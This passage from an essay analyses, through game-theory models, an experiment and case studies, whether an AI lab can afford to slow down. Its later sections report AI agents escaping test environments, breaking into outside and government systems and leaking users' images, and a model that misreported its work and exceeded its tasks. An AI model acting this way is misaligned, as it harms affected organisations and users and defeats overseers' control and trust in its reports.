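The rivals' response barely restores the reformer's chances. At a research share of 10%, the reformer arrives about ten months late, while the rivals slow by only half a month. Short delays reduce a developer's chances much less. If Anthropic's six-week wait before its next main training run delayed its arrival by the full six weeks, its chance in this contest would fall from 33% to 31%.

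Restraint lowers the reformer's chance of winning the prize but raises its chance of survival, and the payoff formula combines the two. When three labs race, each has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 0.956 × 2B, or 0.48B. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, the chance of survival rises from 25% to 32%, and that lab's expected payoff becomes 0.32 × 0.932 × 1.58B, or 0.47B. Its chance of winning falls by more than two-fifths, but its expected payoff falls by only a percent or two.

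Each rival's chance of winning rises to 40%, and the rivals benefit from the same improvement in safety, so their expected payoffs rise by about two-fifths. If the reformer nearly halts, its payoff falls by about a fifth, to 0.38B, while each rival's more than doubles, to about 1B. If a common rule held all three to the same research share, each would expect about 1.6B.

For a board that ignored the risk of catastrophe, the cut to 10% would mean a loss of about 23% instead of a percent or two, even after the rivals respond. People who agree about how the market works could therefore disagree sharply about whether a lab can withstand such a cut.

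Gan's payoff may also overstate what a lab loses by cutting research, because the lab gives the freed computing power to customers and the payoff excludes what they pay. But it understates the loss if falling behind leaves the lab with less money for chips.

### How the loss depends on the size of the danger

The three labs and the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario, like the 18 months, come from the worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project offered its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. The discount rate, the value of the prize and the 50% research share are also assumptions.

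Gan assumes that labs use half their computing power for research, then finds the κ that would make this their best choice. The value therefore doesn't come directly from any of these sources or from market data. At a 75% chance of catastrophe, labs have strong reasons to slow down, so only a prize that depends heavily on speed could keep them racing, and κ comes out high. If labs race for any other reason, such as believing the danger is much smaller, the true value of a head start is lower than the model implies.

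Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Discounting and the uncounted danger to others account for 0.75 points of that, leaving only about 1 point for the contest to explain. This implies a κ of about 0.01, which changes the reformer's loss a great deal.

| | 75% chance of catastrophe | 25% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% | 1.7% |
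| Effect of a year's head start on the odds against a rival | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |
| Reformer's chance of the prize at 25% research | 27% | 32% |
| At 10% research | 19% | 31% |
| At 0.06% research | 1% | 23% |
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule that suits the labs best | 6% | 4% |

These chances assume that the rivals do not respond. They would have little reason to, because the reformer's delay would hardly change their own odds. The calculation that earlier gave a fall from 8.3% to 7.6% gives a fall of less than 0.01 percentage points when the reformer cuts its research to 0.72%, the amount that suits the labs best at this level of danger.

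In this model, a smaller danger therefore puts the first lab to reform at less of a disadvantage, but also makes its reform less useful. Compared with a common rule, racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe when the danger is 75%, and 21 points when it is 25%. The contest for the prize also causes a smaller share of the extra risk when the danger is smaller. Removing the contest alone would close 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule when the danger is 75%, and 69% of it when the danger is 25%. If the labs already counted all the danger their own research adds, removing the contest would close only 39% and 20% of the original gap. The contest and the labs' failure to count all that danger reinforce each other, so neither set of figures gives the contest's true share.

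The method stops working below a danger of about 12%, because labs would then want to use more than half their computing power for research even if a lottery awarded the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the danger is that low, racing would not be evidence that labs value a head start highly.

### Why the models disagree about going first

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a commitment can leave the first reformer better off, while every restraint that Gan reports would leave it worse off. One reason is that speed and safety compete for the same resources in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, so a rival that slows down can use the freed resources to become safer. In Gan's model, every lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety, and slowing down helps only by giving safety research more time.

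A rival's response may depend even more on which labs can cause a catastrophe. In the two-lab example, only the lab that arrived first could cause one. When one lab held back, its rival became more likely to arrive first, and so took more care. In Gan's model, each lab adds to the danger whether or not it wins, so a rival has no such reason to take more care.

The more hopeful result is a reasonable guide when two developers are in a close contest and one moves people and computing power into safety. American labs are in a less favourable position, since at least four of them were nearly level in May 2026. Gan's threshold rises quickly with the number of labs, and adding a third lab to the two-lab example turned a small gain from halving speed into a small loss. A lab that plans a long slowdown should therefore assume that its rivals will not slow down much in response.

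In these models, each lab chooses its speed once and can't revise it as it watches the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms decide from moment to moment whether to stop for good. While the danger is low compared with the profits from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the danger is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if, and only if, its rival does. At that point, if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, one firm's stopping will lead the other to stop too.

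## Predicting rivals who watch each other over time

A lab can slow down, see what its rivals do, and speed up again if they take advantage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models how two firms behave when they can see each other's progress. These firms, unlike those in *Racing to Ruin*, can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like.

### A safety threshold that moves

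At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm gains one unit of capability by racing for one unit of time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard rate may rise as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Because the danger depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety, a pause above the threshold leaves both firms exposed until safety catches up.

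Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

Each firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. The first effect, α, is larger than the second, β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh do not specify the unit of time. If it is ten years, then in one of their worked examples a racing firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10% a year, and the annual discount rate is 30%. Safety advances at half of full speed. The rates illustrate the model and do not come from data on AI companies.

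### When two level firms prefer to pace

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They can keep pace with the threshold together, at speed g, or they can race. The two options are easy to compare because a stream of profit that starts at 1 and shrinks in present value at rate k is worth 1/k in total.

1. If both pace, profit grows at g(α − β) and there is no danger. After discounting, the stream is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)].
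2. If both race, profit grows faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end it. With a constant hazard rate λ, the stream is worth 1/[r + λ − (α − β)].
3. Pacing is at least as good when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

   λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. In the example it is 0.5 × (20% − 10%), or 5% a year, so pacing together is better if the hazard from racing exceeds 5% a year. With a hazard of 9%, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit, compared with 3.45 for racing.

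In the paper's example, the hazard rises during a race. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard. The effective hazard in the example is 9%, and the calculations below use that rate throughout.

A firm in this model counts only its own lost profits. If it also counted harm to everyone else, a lower hazard would be enough to make it prefer pacing.

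### How watching changes the game

Both firms prefer to pace at a hazard of 9%, but that does not mean they will. Suppose each had to choose one speed permanently, without seeing the other's choice. The same method gives these payoffs to one firm, in years of current profit:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 4.00 | 2.56 |
| Firm races | 4.17 | 3.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 3.45.

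When the firms can see each other, a firm that starts to race no longer gets 4.17, because its rival can respond immediately. One strategy that works is for each firm to pace as long as both have always paced, and to race forever once either has raced. A firm that starts to race then gets 3.45 because both end up racing, so each firm keeps pacing and gets 4. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that will race from then on.

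The hazard rate determines which outcomes are possible. The two right-hand columns use the example's rates to compare firms that choose once with the paper's three regions.

| Effective hazard | If the firms choose once | If they watch each other |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race, and prefer to | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| 5% to 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
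| Above 10% | Stag hunt | Pacing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not |

Below the lower limit, (1 − g)(α − β), pacing breaks down because either firm can race alone and do at least as well as in a mutual race. The danger is the same, since the racing firm's own progress sets the frontier, and its rival can be no more capable than if it were racing too. Above the upper limit, (1 − g)α, a firm that is slightly ahead would rather spend some time on the threshold, out of danger, than keep racing, even if its rival uses that time to catch up.

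The outcome between the limits depends on what each firm expects. This range widens when one firm's progress harms the other more. If a rival's progress lowered profits by 15% a year instead of 10%, the lower limit would fall from 5% to 2.5%, while the upper limit would stay at 10%. Fierce competition for customers therefore doesn't prove that the firms are bound to race.

Faster safety research lowers both limits. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits would be 2.5% and 5%, and a hazard of 9% would be high enough to rule out permanent racing. Gan's model was less encouraging because labs responded to better safety research by speeding up. But in that model, three labs compete for a prize and choose their speed only once. Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms and no prize, which removes two of the main obstacles to restraint.

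Among states, repeated contact can also make matters worse. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game strengthens the incentives to compete, as does the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation can become possible only when Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. In both models, shared danger gives the sides a reason to hold back.

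### When one firm is ahead

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader chooses whether to keep racing or let the other firm catch up.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold with a lead of one year of full-speed work. It slows to half speed while the follower races, so the follower catches up after two years. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and slowing down was worth 3.40 years of current profit to the leader, compared with 3.45 for racing throughout. But if the follower begins to pace when it catches up, slowing down is worth 3.70.

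The leader therefore loses 0.05 if an attempt fails and gains 0.25 if it succeeds, so it should try if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to reciprocate. If the lead is one month, the follower catches up in two months, the leader has less to lose, and the threshold falls to about 1%.

A first reformer's prospects are much better here than in the one-shot models, and the result suits American labs in one respect, since their leads are short. But the model leaves out anything that would make a lost lead permanent. A lab that expects a large prize for arriving first, or that would lose the revenue it needs for chips, would need more confidence in its rival. It would also have to persuade several rivals instead of one.

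Starting late makes restraint harder. Suppose two level firms are already above the threshold, where waiting is dangerous. In the example, they prefer to pause together only if safety would catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise, each would rather race on and accept the danger. With a discount rate of 20% instead of 30%, they would wait up to about two years. A leader likewise races forever if safety is too far behind. If safety is closer, the leader may still race briefly before pausing.

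A higher hazard rate makes rivals more willing to stop, but a longer wait makes them less willing. A lab that thinks AI is already ahead of safety research therefore cannot assume that greater danger will make its rivals more willing on balance.

### What a firm can secure by pausing alone

Fudenberg and Koh show, by working backwards, that self-interest limits how much a firm can lose by pausing, even when its rival has promised nothing.

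When both firms are level with the threshold, either can secure the mutual-racing payoff, 3.45 in the example, by racing. If one firm pauses at an earlier moment of this kind, its rival controls the frontier alone. The rival can wait for a while and then move up safely with the threshold until it reaches the later moment, where it is sure of at least the racing payoff. It will not choose a path so dangerous that it would do worse than this. A disaster would hit both firms equally, so the rival's caution also protects the firm that paused.

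The pausing firm is therefore guaranteed somewhat more than it would get from a race. This guarantee raises the value of the rival's position at a still earlier moment, when the rival is the one to pause. Repeating the argument raises the guarantee until it settles at a limit.

This limit also caps the chance of disaster by any date, because each firm must get at least its guarantee in any equilibrium, and a path that was too dangerous would leave them with less. The result requires safety to advance at more than half of full speed, so it doesn't cover the example, where safety advances at exactly half. It also requires both firms to understand the danger, since a rival that thinks its AI is harmless has no reason to be careful.

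### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and labs use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only at deployment, which is also when the capability starts to earn profits and create danger. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. If the lag is six months and g is one half, the lead is three months of full-speed work.

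By the time the rival starts to race in response, it can no longer remove that lead. For a constant hazard, breaking ranks in secret is worth

(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL) × R

where k is r + λ − α + βg and R is the value of a mutual race. The first part is the profit earned before the rival notices, when it is still pacing. The second is the value of the race that follows, including the lasting benefit of the hidden lead. Pacing holds as long as this total is no more than the value of pacing together. The table shows the longest lag that meets this condition at the example's rates.

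| Hazard from racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely great enough to justify restraint. When the danger is much greater, a firm gains little by cheating, even if nobody finds out for years.

The lags in the table are long because the example uses low rates. AI companies' revenues have grown far faster than 20% a year. If every rate were five times as high, each lag would be a fifth as long. Pacing would then survive a lag of up to 15 months at a hazard of 45% a year, but only up to two months at a hazard of 30%.

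Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside a lab and report on its progress before deployment, which is one argument for transparency rules. Transparency also matters for a lab considering reform, because a slowdown that rivals cannot see does nothing to persuade them to join it.

### Should the laggard stop first?

Most discussion of unilateral restraint concerns the leader, but an online essay, *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, argues that the side that is behind should stop instead. In its scenario, two sides are racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The first side to build it either controls the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. A pause makes that loss of control less likely.

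If the laggard cannot win, it can only influence how dangerous its defeat will be. Continuing to race pushes the leader to hurry, so the laggard can reduce the danger by visibly pausing and letting the leader take its time. The leader can then pause too, because it will still win if it restarts as soon as the laggard does.

For the laggard to do better by pausing, the essay requires that:

- it cannot catch up while both sides keep their current speeds
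- the leader will not slow down on its own by enough to be overtaken
- the laggard would rather live in a world the leader controls than see AI take over
- coming second has no value that would make it worth racing on.

When the laggard pauses, the leader should pause too if it can tell when the laggard restarts, the laggard could not catch up after both restart, and no new technical approach will appear in the meantime that lets the laggard overtake.

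Under these conditions, the laggard does not need to trust the leader. If the leader is 30% likely to respond by pausing too, and its pause would cut the risk of takeover by 5 percentage points, the laggard's pause reduces the risk by 1.5 points, and the laggard gives up nothing. This holds whether the laggard thinks the original risk was high or low.

The weak point is that the laggard must have almost no chance of winning. Suppose it values its own safe victory at 1, the leader's at 0.5 and a takeover at 0, and the risk of takeover is 20%. If its chance of winning is w, it loses 0.8 × w × 0.5 by giving up that chance and gains 0.015 × 0.5 from the 1.5-point reduction in risk. It therefore does better to race if its chance of winning is above about 2%. If the leader were certain to respond, and its pause would cut the risk by 10 points, the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

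No leading American lab is that far behind, since only a month or two separates them. Chinese labs are further back, but the essay's argument requires near certainty that they cannot win, and they have often progressed quickly. With more than two competitors, all but the leader would have to pause.

For companies, the condition about second place also doesn't hold, since customers pay for models that are not the best. This explains why the laggard in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* races to catch up instead. Its profit rises with every improvement, and there is no finish line after which its work is worthless. Slowing down would even make the leader less willing to wait for it.

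The essay warns that trying to create these conditions could be harmful, because the leader's surest way to make a laggard's position hopeless is to race harder. In May 2026 its author added that they no longer agreed with most of it. They thought AI progress might not be smooth enough for the scenario to happen this way, and a short pause seemed far too little to solve the problem of keeping AI under control.

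### An experiment with a simulated race

All these models assume that people calculate correctly. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people behave when they can see a rival's moves. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

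Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

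The incentive to get slightly ahead was enormous. These are a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict their moves. The payoffs may help explain the first result, because a single Unsafe move that wins the race is worth almost as much at 90% as at 60%.

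The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time and was the least cautious in both the averages and the regressions, although the caption of one figure gives the opposite direction. The gap is hard to interpret because 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

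### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. When a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis included. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65% to 70%.

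Some of this apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs. If both members of a pair are reckless throughout, each will seem to be copying the other. In a supplementary analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect is less than half as large as in the main results and narrowly misses statistical significance. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, but this pattern weakened too when the analysis included more factors.

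The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. In one of the fullest analyses, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in the version that left out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimate points slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead taking more risks. The simpler analyses, which average over all these situations, also point slightly that way.

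The researchers then simulated a population that could choose among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 10%, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the copying strategy that started with Unsafe did best, and at 90%, the one that started with Safe did. This suggests that starting with restraint is advantageous when the danger to oneself is high and the rival tends to respond in kind. But the simulation fitted the participants' behaviour best when the researchers assumed that choices were highly random.

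The experiment supports the idea that rivals respond to one another, which any conditional promise depends on. It does not test the mechanism in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where one firm's recklessness can ruin both, because a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner. Every participant could see the rival's moves, so there was no comparison with a race in which moves were hidden. The researchers also did not vary how much competition people faced. Deciding how to compete for a £2 prize is also very different from making a board decision that will take months to carry out and that investors, staff and governments will all try to influence.

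### Strategy exercises

Exercises with experienced participants involve more realistic decisions but fewer people. The largest record comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which players represent the United States, China and AI developers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that recurred in 43 games over four years. The paper relies on the experience of the people who ran the games, and does not compare otherwise identical games with and without a player who held back. Such a record is a good source of possible responses that a formal model leaves out, but it cannot show how likely any of them is.

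A RAND exercise shows more directly what a government's response might depend on. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which participants advised the US president. In the scenario, China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said that it had reached AGI itself and asked for government support.

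Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them had the same news about China, so they disagreed because they held different beliefs about how much being first would matter and how dangerous AGI would be.

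This fits the formal models, in which the same two quantities determine whether a side races. A first reformer therefore cannot predict a government's response from that government's capabilities alone, and the response might change with the people in office. Predd and colleagues add that participants wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, including China's timetable and the company's claim to have reached AGI. The exercise did not test how Beijing would react to American restraint, which is the response that matters most to an American first reformer, because China's decision to race was already part of the scenario.

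## What happened to AI developers that held back

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says a lab that pauses while its rivals carry on "could lose years of work and its place at the frontier". No lab has stopped long enough to test that, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models or training for about a week to about a year.

| Case | What the lab held back | For how long | What followed |
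|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions of the model | Nine months for the largest | Others copied it before the full release, but OpenAI led again in 2020 |
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022 | The whole model | About a year | ChatGPT reached the public first |
| Anthropic, Mythos, 2026 | General access | From April | Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter |
| OpenAI, training pauses, 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | Two weeks, then 6 to 11 days | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the pauses |
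| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The whole model | Permanently, though a successor was out by mid-November | Annualized revenue stayed flat for two months |

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest of the four versions immediately, the next two in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then others had caught up. In August two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large.

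The delay did OpenAI no visible harm. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, during the staged release, and OpenAI took a clear lead with GPT-3 in 2020. But OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in 2019, so it gave up very little revenue, and its own researchers could use the full model throughout.

Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring but kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the rest of the field. Claude came out the following March, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4. By then, ChatGPT had been available since November and had passed an estimated 100 million users.

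Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the public arrival of such chatbots by well under a year and gave a rival the benefit of being first. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue by the third quarter of 2026, mostly by selling to businesses. Nobody can say how much more it would have earned if it had released Claude first. A lab can evidently recover from a late start, but Anthropic needed more than three years to do so, and investors who would pay for its computing power in the meantime.

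### Restricting Mythos

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them. The restriction was still in place in August, when MacRumors (2026) listed Apple among the companies with access. Anthropic could therefore sell the model to some customers and learn from how they used it.

OpenAI reached a similar point about four months later, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model, Astra. It launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest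 hacking abilities. Anthropic's main rival thus imposed a similar restriction instead of taking advantage of Anthropic's. OpenAI's safety rules required extra safeguards at that level of ability, so it might have done the same without Anthropic's example.

The restriction gave defenders about five months to find and repair flaws before an open-weight model with comparable abilities arrived. After that, it protected them much less.

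The restriction's effect on sales is unclear. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, when the restriction began, and by about 47% in the third. The restriction covered nearly all of both quarters, so it does not explain why growth slowed. Public rankings don't clarify the effect either, because Epoch AI's May figures for Anthropic left out Mythos.

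### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it continued smaller-scale work, and that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The large run restarted on August 28, about a month after the pause began, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

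The second pause was shorter but more complete. On September 20 another agent got onto the internet without permission, and OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes one of the company's safety leads, who wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped". Inference means running a model, so OpenAI's own staff could not use these models either. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that the restart covered internal use as well as training.

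Anthropic did not join the first pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI announced the pause, that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on about September 1, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might have launched earlier without the extra safety work, but it was still in time to compete with Anthropic's new model.

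A loss of this size would barely show in the rankings, because the confidence intervals on Epoch AI's index are several months wide.

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% in the quarter that contained the first pause and the start of the second. Growth had been slower before then, and it picked up as demand increased for OpenAI's newer models and business products. The rise does not show that the pauses did no commercial harm, because a lab that pauses training can still sell its existing models. Any lost sales would come later, when the next model is late or weaker than it would have been.

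The safeguards introduced during the first pause may delay OpenAI as much as the pauses themselves. In August it estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Gan's formula gives an upper limit on the delay if all of a lab's research needs monitoring, so that research that used to take 1 unit of computing power now takes 1.2. A lab that would have arrived after 18 months then arrives after 12 × log₂(1 + √1.2 × 1.828), or 19.0 months. The delay is about a month at most, and less if much of the lab's research needs no monitoring.

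### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI moved on to later models, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, although the Associated Press had called the decision a delay.

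Customers therefore waited less than seven weeks beyond the earliest planned date for a new top model, and they had other recent models to use in the meantime. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week before the cancellation. OpenAI mainly lost the chance to sell a better model in October.

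### Did the shelving flatten OpenAI's revenue?

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That revenue was about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The flat period began at about the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, but the timing alone does not show that the shelving caused it.

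OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing", that its advertising business was expanding fast, and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended before the flat months began, so the doubling does not contradict the report.

The Journal's sources at least partly blamed the shortfall on GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release. Several early testers disliked it, and one did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Landymore (2026) adds in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI also faced strong competition from Anthropic for business customers. Google's new model, Neon, probably explains little of the shortfall because it appeared only in late November.

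The shelving could still have contributed. If GPT-6.1 had been on sale in October, some customers might have spent more, and the poor reception of its successor might have mattered less. But a model that misled users and exceeded its instructions might have driven customers away. To separate these effects, an analyst would need OpenAI's sales forecasts from before and after the decision, and records of which customers left and why.

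The figure is also uncertain. Landymore explains that OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates the number, and the Journal's sources were anonymous. Even without growth, $50 billion a year comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than OpenAI took in between July and September.

The report allows a rough upper limit on the loss. If $50 billion was 20% below what OpenAI had expected, the company had expected about $62.5 billion, and the gap is about $1 billion a month. If the shelving caused the whole gap, which nobody has reported, OpenAI lost at most about $2 billion in sales by the end of November. That is a large sum, but a source told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

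### What carrying on cost

The pauses may have been partly a result of earlier haste. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a United Nations panel's brief, report that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring at the time did not cover all training and testing in which models used tools. Wider monitoring in the spring would have used computing power, but it might have caught the problem before OpenAI had to stop training.

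*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach of Hugging Face as serious, though with limited immediate consequences. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia, and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The agents also leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

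After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model in development had got into another organisation's system during testing, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026), a member of the US Congress. Anthropic's confidence in August is harder to assess because, although it avoided a pause like OpenAI's, its safeguards had also failed.

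Governments may now add to these costs. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) says fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion a year in sales, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. Losing access to European customers would cost much more. Some lawyers think the law exempts research testing. If they are right, the fine and the loss of market access may not apply.

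Most of the harm fell on other people, but the harm to OpenAI was still considerable. Besides the pauses, it deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the July breach, according to Fortune (2026).

### Can a steadier pace be just as fast?

Parrack compares a lab that avoids such setbacks to a distance runner who keeps a steady pace and may finish before one who sprints.

The strength of this argument depends on how much time a lab running at full speed loses to setbacks. If it loses one month in six, it makes five months of progress in half a year. That is slightly more time than OpenAI lost in the second half of 2026, when its two pauses totaled 20 to 25 days. A lab with no setbacks would make the same progress at 5/6, or 83%, of full speed. If a steadier pace prevented only half of the lost time, the lab would have 5.5 working months and would need to run at 5/5.5, or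 91%, of full speed to match that progress.

If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, those speeds require 69% and 83% of the usual research computing power. The lab could cut that computing power by 17% to 31% and lose no time. Halving it would reduce the lab's research speed to 71% of normal, and the lab would fall behind the sprinting lab even if it never had an accident. The setbacks argument supports a modest slowdown, but the large ones that some safety advocates want would need another justification.

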